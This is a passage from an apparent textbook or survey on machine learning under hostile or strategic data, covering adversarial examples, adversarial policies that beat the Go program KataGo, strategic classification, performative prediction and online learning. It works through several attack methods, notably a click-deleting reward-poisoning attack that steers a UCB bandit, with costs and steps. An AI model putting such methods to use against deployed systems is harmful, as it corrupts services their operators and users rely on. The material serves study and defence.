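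Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks make these errors because they have learned something true about the data. A feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label $y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. It is useful but fragile if an attacker's small change $\delta$ can reverse that agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

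In the spam filter, the word "meeting" is a fragile feature. In photographs, fragile features might be faint patterns that people don't notice. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor a dog's ears over such a pattern if both predict the label.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture so that a standard network classified it as a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested the network on ordinary pictures with the right labels.

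In one version of the experiment, a fixed rule shifted the labels, so that all the pictures of one class got the label of the same other class. A network that learned from the visible content would then get almost every test picture wrong, and one that learned nothing would get 10% right. The network trained on the shifted labels got 43.7% right. With randomly chosen labels the figure was 63.3%, and with the original training set 95.3%. The network must have picked up real information about the classes from changes that people can barely see.

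This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Both networks learned from similar data, so they probably rely on similar fragile features. Among the network designs Ilyas and colleagues tried, those that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also easier to fool with examples made for the original network.

#### Too little data

Another explanation is that robust classifiers need more training data. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each of which averages $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A classifier can be built from a single example by using that example's feature values as weights. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out over 10,000 features, so the classifier gets fewer than one in 10,000 new examples wrong.

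An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.5 moves every feature in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. The noise then no longer cancels, and the classifier gets nearly everything wrong. If the learner averages ten examples instead of using one, the weights are less noisy and the error under attack is only about 0.5%.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that no learning method can avoid needing these extra examples. In their version, the noise grows with the number of features, up to the limit that ordinary learning can tolerate. One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. The theorem applies to bell-shaped data, not photographs. But they also found that networks trained to withstand attacks on CIFAR-10 withstood them much better on their training pictures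 than on new ones, which is what a shortage of data would produce.

#### Limits from learning theory

Some theorists have argued that nearby errors are unavoidable when inputs have many features. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and a classifier gets 0.1% of them wrong. Wherever those errors are, at least half of all inputs lie within 3.1 standard deviations of one, and 99% lie within 5.4. These distances are short when there are 10,000 features, because a typical input is then 100 standard deviations from the centre. Other theorists have constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computing.

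I would not put much weight on these results for photographs, which do not follow a round bell curve. People also recognize the altered pictures easily, so a much more robust classifier is possible. Ilyas and colleagues made a second training set meant to keep only the robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a noticeably more robust network. Its pictures had as many pixels as before, so the number of pixels can't be the whole explanation.

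### Two kinds of error

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that fragile features explain every adversarial example. In a 2019 comment on their paper, Preetum Nakkiran described adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than separate patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful fragile features are, arguing that a truly useful feature should also support other kinds of learning.

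Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how many adversarial examples depend on features of the data and how many on quirks of one network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting point. If an altered picture also changed the other four networks' predictions, the researchers attributed its effect to features that all five had learned. If those predictions barely changed, they called the picture a *bug*.

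The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network and for one trained with *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from pictures that an attack has already altered. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the bug columns count only successful attacks.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary: robust accuracy | Ordinary: bugs | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: bugs |
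|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Weak attacks mostly find bugs, and stronger ones mostly manipulate shared features. The exact shares depend on how a bug is defined. Under a stricter definition, the 64.3% in the top row falls to 23.1%. The method also assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn much the same features, which may not be true of every network design.

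A separate test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues made some adversarial examples designed not to fool the other networks. After small random changes, such as a slight rotation or crop, about 86% of those examples went back to their correct label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

The two kinds also respond to different remedies. *Sharpness-aware minimization*, a training method that looks for a solution that still works when the network's weights change slightly, removed many of the bugs. But an attacker could still manipulate the shared features with about as small a change to the input as in an ordinary network. Adversarial training made the required change about four times as large.

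Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the supposedly robust training set. At a change of 3 per pixel, a network trained on it had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary network. At a change of 8, its robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They explain that the new network had learned fragile features from the robust pictures too. So removing fragile features from the data is harder than the 2019 experiment suggested.

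Greater robustness can also mean lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Goodfellow compared an ordinary image classifier with a more robust one that had this drawback. The robust one was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of the inputs were adversarial. That figure is uncertain because a better attack might lower the accuracy of either classifier.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is a favourable place to test whether these weaknesses disappear once a system is good enough, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and learn by playing against an opponent. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It then searches ahead, and the amount of searching per move is measured in *visits*. It learned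 mainly from games against itself, which is called *self-play*.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The first successful attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. After 20.4 days of computing on one graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, the attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attack lost all 1,000 games.

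Researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo, a Go program. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. Training the attacker took 2,223 processor days, 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

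More searching helped KataGo less than one might expect. The attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Against the unpatched program, the attacker won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on good home equipment.

Yet human amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go, while KataGo beats any human who plays normally. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

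### What self-play left out

KataGo's training data came from games between two copies of the same strong player. Such a player rarely has a reason to try the odd sequence of moves that leads to a vulnerable ring. If one copy did, the other would probably misjudge the position in the same way and fail to exploit the mistake. So a rule for judging whether a group is safe could work in almost every training game and still be wrong about rings. The search doesn't fully correct this, because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

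In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has far too many positions for a real program to reach that strategy, and the program's training concentrates on positions that strong play produces. A win rate against strong opponents is a test score on those positions.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, consider self-play the likely cause, mainly because they ruled out another candidate. KataGo's developer had suggested that the fault might lie in its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might fail to recognize a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different design, a vision transformer, to professional level. It had the same weakness, and even lost 2.5% of games to the original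 attacker, which had never trained against it. They did not train a comparable program without self-play, which would be a more direct test.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win a game in 50 against a version that used only 32 search visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor days, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move.

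Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo that had more than twice as much of this training. They also ran their own, longer contest, in which the attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The third defence they tested was the vision transformer.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
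| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | An attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker in most games, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But that attacker needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program. Nearly all the new attacks were variations on the ring, with different shapes or different stones inside it. A human who understood the trick would hardly notice the difference, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

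Finding a new attack took much more computing than defending against a known one. In the nine-round contest, the attacker's training used 18 times as much computing as KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or training against a population of different opponents instead of a single copy of the program. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while attackers look for a weakness. It would then be training on games that its attackers had chosen, which brings back the danger of poisoning.

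## What happens when people adjust to a model without attacking it?

The attackers in the previous sections all wanted a model to make mistakes. People who apply for a loan or a school place only want to be accepted, and may well deserve to be. But if they know which information a model uses, they can change that information, and the data then depend on the model as they do in an attack.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an admissions program that predicts applicants' success from the number of books their parents own. Studies have found that children do better at school if their parents own many books. But books are cheap, and parents who know how the program works can buy many that nobody reads. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

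Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game with two moves. The school publishes a rule, and each applicant then changes his features if doing so gets him accepted and acceptance is worth more to him than the effort or expense of the change. The school wants to judge applicants by their original features. The applicant reasons much like the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model, but the applicant's interests are not opposed to the school's, because both gain when the school admits a good student.

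Suppose an admissions score runs from 0 to 100, and applicants whose honest score is at least 60 are qualified. The effort of faking a higher score is proportional to the points added, and adding 20 points takes as much effort as a place is worth. If the school sets the bar at 60, everyone with an honest score above 40 gets in. If it raises the bar to 80, reaching it is still worthwhile for applicants with honest scores above 60, but not for those below 60. The school then makes no mistakes, even though many of the scores it sees are false.

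Raising the acceptance threshold is enough when one number can summarize how costly an applicant's features are to reach, and the cost of a change is the increase in that number. Hardt and colleagues call such costs *separable* and give an efficient algorithm for them that, with enough examples, comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. But *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes the condition as unrealistic, because it implies that of any two applicants, one can imitate the other at no cost. If one has many books and poor marks, and the other has few books and good marks, it is hard to see which one could do so.

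Without the condition, the problem is much harder. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a family of classifiers learnable from ordinary data can stop being learnable once people respond, even when the costs are very simple.

### Gaming and real improvement

Studying for an exam may make a child a better student, whereas owning unread books does not. If the school's rule rewards exam marks, some applicants will raise their marks by learning more, and the rule will have changed who is qualified.

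In the example, suppose half of every added point reflects real learning. With the bar at 70, an applicant who starts at 50 can only just reach it, and his true level rises to 60, which makes him qualified. The school can therefore lower the bar from 80 to 70 without admitting anyone unqualified. If all of the added points were real, the bar could drop to 60. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves a more general version for a single feature, where the cost of changing it is proportional to the size of the change. It shows that the best threshold when people can improve lies between the one that ignores their response and the one that treats every change as gaming.

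A school that wrongly treats all change as gaming will therefore set the bar too high. It will turn away people who would have become qualified, and it may never find out, because the high bar gave them no reason to make the effort.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

With the bar at 80 the school makes no mistakes, but a qualified applicant with an honest score of 65 has to fake 15 points to get in. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost a qualified person must incur to be accepted. If honest scores of qualified applicants are spread evenly from 60 to 100, half of them are below the bar, and those applicants have to spend half the value of a place on average. The burden is therefore a quarter of the value of a place, compared with zero when the bar was at 60.

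Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally, provided that looking more qualified takes more effort or money and looking less qualified takes none. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the best naive rule also imposes a higher burden. They argue that institutions should often choose a bar between the two extremes. For example, an aid organization after a disaster doesn't have the resources to help everyone who games its rule, but the people who most need help may also be the least able to prove it.

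The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose each extra point is twice the burden for a second group of applicants, perhaps because they have less money or less information about the rule. Their total burden is then half the value of a place instead of a quarter, and the gap between the groups grows as the bar rises. Qualified applicants in this group with scores between 60 and 70 will not think the bar worth reaching, so the school rejects them and is no longer perfectly accurate. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) points out that Hardt and colleagues' guarantee does not carry over to groups with different burdens.

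Even when raising a score is equally hard for everyone, a higher threshold burdens a group more if its qualified members start with lower scores. In the 301,536 American credit scores that Milli and colleagues studied, black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When the researchers assumed that each extra point took a fixed amount of effort, raising the threshold widened the gap in burden at every amount they tried. The data do not show how much effort an extra point takes or how borrowers would respond to a higher threshold.

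### When a prediction changes the outcome

A model's decisions can affect outcomes even if nobody tries to influence the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a customer a high interest rate because it considers them likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely. Similarly, a traffic forecast sends drivers onto other roads, and a crime forecast may send police who deter the crime.

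They call such predictions *performative*. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, deploying the model produces a distribution $D(\theta)$, and the model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Strategic classification is a special case, in which $D(\theta)$ is the original population after everyone has responded to the rule.

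When people adjust to a model, it can be good in two senses. A model is *stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it would itself produce.

As an example, suppose a music service has to decide how heavily to promote a song. Promotion at level $t$ brings in $zt$, where $z$ is the song's measured appeal, but costs $t^2/2$ because it displaces other songs. The loss is

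$$\ell(z;t)=\frac{t^2}{2}-zt$$

For any fixed average of $z$, the best $t$ equals that average. But listeners come to like what they often hear, so the average of $z$ is $1+0.25t$. The service starts at $t=0$, measures an average appeal of 1, and sets $t=1$. The appeal rises to 1.25, so it sets $t=1.25$, and after the next measurement $t=1.3125$. Each round divides the distance to $4/3$ by four. At $t=4/3$ the average appeal is also $4/3$, so this is the stable point.

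The optimum is higher. Substituting the average appeal into the loss gives

$$\mathrm{PR}(t)=\frac{t^2}{2}-(1+0.25t)\,t=0.25t^2-t$$

which is lowest at $t=2$. The performative risk is −1 there and about −0.89 at the stable point. Retraining cannot stay at the optimum because it takes the appeal as given. At $t=2$ the average appeal is only 1.5, so a service that retrained would cut its promotion to 1.5, although part of that appeal exists only because of the promotion.

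### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is *$\gamma$-strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards in $\theta$ by at least $\gamma$ everywhere and so has one clear minimum.
- The loss is *$\beta$-jointly smooth*, which means that its slope in $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in $\theta$ or in the data.
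- The distribution is *$\varepsilon$-sensitive*, with $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. When the parameters change by some amount, the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times that amount. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

This follows from comparing what happens when retraining starts from two different models. If their parameters are a distance $s$ apart, the data they produce are at most $\varepsilon s$ apart. The slopes of the two average losses then differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon s$. Because each loss curves by at least $\gamma$, the parameters that minimize them are at most $\varepsilon\beta s/\gamma$ apart. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two models closer together and multiplies the distance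 to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

In the music example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1. If promotion shifts every listener's rating equally, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and the condition holds. The table shows what happens when the response is stronger, including a case where listeners tire of a promoted song.

| Round | Average of z is 1 + 0.25t | Average of z is 1 + 1.5t | Average of z is 1 − 1.5t |
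|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.3125 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.328 | 8.125 | −1.625 |
| 5 | 1.332 | 13.19 | 3.44 |

With a response of 1.5, a stable point exists at −2, but each round of retraining moves $t$ further from it. With a response of −1.5, a stable point exists at 0.4, but each round moves $t$ past it to the other side, and further from it than before.

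For each of the three conditions, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where retraining fails without it. In one case, the loss is linear, which makes it convex but not strongly convex, and the model can alternate between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data responds to it. In another, the outcome is 1 if the model's prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable point exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in the outcome commonly arise when someone acts on whether a prediction is above a threshold, as a bank does when it approves a loan.

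Other work relaxes the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can converge with a non-convex loss under a slightly different assumption about the response. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers the case where only part of the data responds to the model. If a share $\alpha$ never responds, the limit on $\varepsilon$ rises to $\gamma/((1-\alpha)\beta)$. With a response of 1.5, the music service's retraining would converge if more than a third of listeners ignored its promotion.

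The theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require $\varepsilon$ to be below half the original limit, and the number of examples they need for their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features.

### A stable model can be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss changes by at most $L$ times any change in the data, a stable point and an optimum are never more than $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart. In the first music example, if $t$ must be between 0 and 2, then $L=2$ and the bound is 1, while the true distance is two thirds.

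The bound is less reassuring when the response is stronger. With a response of 0.6, retraining still converges, to $t=2.5$, but the performative risk is now $-0.1t^2-t$, which keeps falling as $t$ grows. If the service can raise $t$ no higher than 10, its risk there would be −20, compared with about −3.1 at the stable point. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable point is the worst available choice.

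A stable model can also pass the usual checks. Suppose a bank's predictions are entirely self-fulfilling, so that a customer given a 50% risk of default defaults half the time. If the bank predicts 50% for everyone, half of them default, and the predictions look perfectly calibrated. But they do not distinguish one customer from another, and nobody would have defaulted if the bank had predicted 0% for everyone. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) uses simple examples to show that predictions can match the outcomes they help to cause and still explain none of the variation in them.

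### What people do when they know the rule

The best field evidence on how people respond comes from Kenya, where many lenders use phone records to decide on loans. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app like the lenders' and recruited 1,557 people to install it. The app paid them a flat fee in some weeks and in others paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. Each extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5.

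The researchers used these responses to estimate how costly each behaviour is to change. In their model, a person who would gain $\beta$ from each unit of a behaviour, and for whom changing it by $\delta$ costs $c\delta^2/2$, changes it by $\beta/c$. A rule that allows for this is the one that minimizes the average of

$$\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\beta\big(x_i+\beta/c_i\big)\Big)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the true value for person $i$, such as their income, and $x_i$ is their normal behaviour. This is a performative optimum, because the formula counts the rule's own effect on behaviour. If $c$ were the same for everyone, all participants would move by the same amount and the constant $\beta_0$ could cancel it. Most of the damage comes from differences between people. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile found gaming 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

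In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as, for instance, a high earner. Some participants saw only the offer, and others also saw the formula. Revealing the formula reduced the performance of ordinary rules by 23% on average, and that of robust rules, which were designed to withstand gaming, by about 8%. The online appendix to the revised paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), gives errors predicted from the researchers' fitted model of behaviour. For income, revealing the formula increases the predicted error by 8.5% with an ordinary rule and by 0.2% with a robust one. For intelligence, both increases are below half a percent.

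Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, even before anyone had a reason to game it. So the experiment is better evidence of how people respond than of how well a lender's rule would hold up.

Björkegren and colleagues also cite two cases from public policy. After a census included a question about flat-screen televisions, people underreported ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to seem less wealthy. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula used to decide who could receive benefits, and the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

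People may adjust to a model even without knowing its rule. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI is assessing them, because they believe it values analytical qualities. The research consisted of twelve studies with 13,342 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*. If an employer trains a model on interviews conducted by people, applicants may therefore behave differently when the model assesses them, whether or not their guess about it is right.

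All of these studies measured changes in what people did or reported, but none tested whether a prediction changed the outcome it predicted, as in the example of the bank's interest rate. Testing this in the bank's case would require giving similar customers different predictions and comparing how many default.

### Can the response be known well enough?

One objection to this theory is that an institution seldom knows how people will respond. Hardt and colleagues assume the school knows the applicants' costs. Perdomo and colleagues do not assume the decision-maker knows $D(\theta)$, and retraining does not require it. But without knowing $\varepsilon$, nobody can tell in advance whether retraining will converge or how far from the optimum it will end. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, periodic retraining sometimes converged slowly or not at all.

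A classifier designed to anticipate gaming may need only a rough guess of how easily people can change the features it uses. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site, half of them spam. They guessed that spammers can easily add words but not followers, then simulated spammers for whom the difficulty of making changes differed from that guess. Their classifier still did better than a standard one, even when there was little gaming. However, the simulated spammers responded in the general way that the method expects.

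Another approach is to learn the response from data. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the learner knows neither people's true features nor their costs. In each round, it publishes a rule, observes the altered features and then the correct label, and improves the rule. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides confidence intervals for performative settings, which can help a decision-maker judge how precise such estimates are.

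Experiments like the one in Kenya measure the response directly, but they are expensive and would require a real lender to apply different rules to similar customers. Björkegren and colleagues tried asking people hypothetical questions instead. The answers implied that outgoing calls were about 1.4 times as hard to change as outgoing texts, while the experiment put the ratio near 14. Even so, for income, a rule based on the survey achieved about four fifths of the predicted benefit of one based on the experiment. For intelligence, it had no benefit, though there was hardly any damage to prevent.

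None of these methods works well if the response keeps changing. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, but people need time to work out a rule. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A lender that measured its customers' responses in the first month might badly underestimate the gaming a year later. Björkegren and colleagues tried to anticipate this by using focus groups to find the most effective ways of manipulating each behaviour and, before the experiment began, by discussing with every participant how to change their phone use.

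## Do learners designed for hostile data avoid the problem?

The learners in the previous sections all relied on some limit on the source of their data, such as a fixed distribution, a small share of contaminated data or a mild response from the people they judge. *Online learning*, a branch of theory that goes back to James Hannan's work in 1957, needs no such limit. The learner repeatedly chooses one of $k$ options, sees the loss each option would have brought in that round, and adjusts before the next one. The losses may come from chance, from a changing world or from an enemy who knows the learner's program.

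Such a learner cannot promise a low total loss, since an enemy could make every option cost 1 in every round. The theory therefore compares the learner with the best single option. Let $\ell_t(i)$, between 0 and 1, be the loss of option $i$ in round $t$, and let $i_t$ be the learner's choice. Its *regret* after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i_t)-\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i)$$

A learner has low regret if its expected regret per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, whatever the losses.

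### Multiplicative weights

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every deterministic rule fails, including the obvious one of choosing the option with the lowest total loss so far. An opponent who knows the rule can predict each choice, give it a loss of 1 and give all the other options 0. Over $T$ rounds, the learner loses $T$. Only one option takes a loss each round, so with at least two options, the best one loses at most $T/2$ and the regret is at least $T/2$.

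A rule called *multiplicative weights* makes the learner's choice random. Suppose the options are spam filters, and a filter's loss is 1 for each message it labels wrongly. Every filter starts with a weight of 1, and the learner follows a filter with probability proportional to its weight. After each message, the learner multiplies the weight of every filter that was right by $1+\varepsilon$. With three filters and $\varepsilon=1$, if the first two are right about one message and only the first is right about the next, the weights become 4, 2 and 1. The learner then follows the first filter 57% of the time. An opponent who knows these weights still doesn't know which filter the learner will follow next.

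A short argument shows why this works. Let $p_t$ be the learner's chance of labelling message $t$ correctly, which is the share of the total weight on filters that get it right. The message multiplies the total weight by $1+\varepsilon p_t$, which is at most $e^{\varepsilon p_t}$. If $G$ is the sum of all the $p_t$, the total weight ends at no more than $k\,e^{\varepsilon G}$. The best filter, with $G^*$ correct labels, has a weight of $(1+\varepsilon)^{G^*}$ on its own. One filter can't weigh more than all of them together, so

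$$(1+\varepsilon)^{G^*}\le k\,e^{\varepsilon G},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad G\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,G^*-\frac{\ln k}{\varepsilon}$$

Setting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ keeps the expected regret below $2\sqrt{T\ln k}$. With ten filters and a million messages, the learner is expected to make at most about 3,000 more mistakes than the best filter, or 0.3% of the messages. With 1,000 filters, the bound rises only to about 5,300.

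Barreno and colleagues proposed this as a defence against poisoning, even when the attacker controls all the training data. The options, or *experts*, would be classifiers that each resist a different kind of attack. To defeat the combination, an attacker would need an attack that works against every expert. If he found one, the defender could add a new expert designed to stop it.

However, the guarantee compares the combination with a single expert over the whole period. Suppose spammers divide their mail evenly among ten disguises, and each of ten filters recognizes a different one. Each filter misses 90% of the spam, so the combination can miss slightly more than 90% and still meet the guarantee, even though every message could have been caught by one of the filters.

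### Bandits that trust their rewards

A news site that shows a reader one article finds out whether they click on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. Theorists call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Many bandit learners are again built on the assumption of a fixed source, in which each option's rewards come from its own unchanging distribution.

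One popular family of these learners, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), gives each option a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the highest score. The bonus shrinks each time the learner tries the option and grows slowly while it doesn't, so the learner occasionally retries options that look poor. For the version called UCB1, the expected number of times it picks an option whose average reward is $\Delta$ below the best is at most about

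$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who can change a reward before the learner sees it. Suppose readers click on article A 60% of the time and on article B 50% of the time, and the attacker wants the site to show B. Whenever a reader clicks on A, he deletes the click with probability one half. A then appears to attract clicks 30% of the time, 0.2 less than B. Over a million rounds, the learning algorithm UCB1 shows A at most about $8\ln(10^6)/0.2^2$, or 2,800, times. The attacker needs to interfere only in those rounds, and he deletes at most about 830 clicks. The site shows B, the less popular article, in the other 99.7% of rounds. Over ten million rounds, he would have to interfere in only about 3,200.

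UCB1's guarantee still holds here, but for the altered rewards. It learns well because it quickly drops options that appear poor, which also means the attacker needs to alter few rewards. Adding clicks to B would take many more changes, because the attacker would have to continue for as long as the site showed B.

The attacker in this example needs some idea of how popular the articles are, but Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker does not always need this knowledge. Each time the learner tries an option other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward until that option's average is below the target's by a margin that allows for errors in his estimates. The total amount he changes the rewards still grows only with $\log T$.

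Jun and colleagues simulated this attack with two options. One learner, *ε-greedy*, usually picked the option with the best average reward and sometimes picked one at random. It chose the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. A UCB learner chose the worse option in all but two of ten million rounds under attack and in 156 without it. But the simulated attacker could lower a reward by any amount, so one extreme value could make the learner avoid an option for a very long time. On a website, the lowest reward is zero, for a missing click, so the 2,800 rounds in the news example are a better guide.

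*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces the total alteration needed to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$ and proves the first lower bound on the alteration such an attack requires. Either version of the attack requires access to the reward data. Jun and colleagues point out that large recommendation systems often collect rewards and update the learner in separate modules, so an attacker could alter the data as it passes between them.

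### What tolerance costs

EXP3 adapts multiplicative weights to bandit problems and assumes nothing about the rewards. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives its regret bound as $\sqrt{7Tk\ln k}$, which is about 3,100 for two options and a million rounds. With fixed rewards and a gap of 0.2 between the options, UCB1's bound is about 550. An operator who chooses EXP3 therefore gets a weaker guarantee when nobody is attacking.

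EXP3 doesn't stop the click-deleting attacker either. If A appears worse by 0.2, a learner with regret of at most 3,100 can show A no more than about 15,600 times. The attacker has to interfere in up to 15,600 rounds instead of 2,800, but the site still shows B more than 98% of the time. The guarantee applies to the rewards the learner receives, and after the attacker's deletions those rewards don't show that readers prefer A.

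Thodoris Lykouris, Vahab Mirrokni and Renato Paes Leme published a bandit learner in 2018 that does tolerate altered rewards. According to Jun and colleagues, the attacker in that model has less power in one respect, because he must prepare his changes to all options before the learner chooses. The measured size of his attack also includes changes to options that the learner then doesn't pick. To make A look unpopular under these rules, he would have to lower its average reward by 0.3 in each of the million rounds, a total of 300,000 instead of 830. The two results don't contradict each other, because an attack that is small by one measure can be extremely large by the other.

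Even under these rules, an attacker can make any learner, however tolerant, lose reward in proportion to the total alteration. Suppose A is better than B by 0.1 per round, and an attacker hides the difference for 10,000 rounds, for a total alteration of 1,000. The learner receives the same rewards as it would if B were better and the attacker were hiding that. In at least one of the two situations, it will on average pick the worse option at least half the time and lose at least $0.1\times5{,}000=500$.

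### Losses that regret leaves out

Regret is also a limited measure when the opponent reacts to the learner. It compares the learner's loss with the loss another option would have had against the same moves by the opponent, even though the opponent might have moved differently if the learner had chosen that option.

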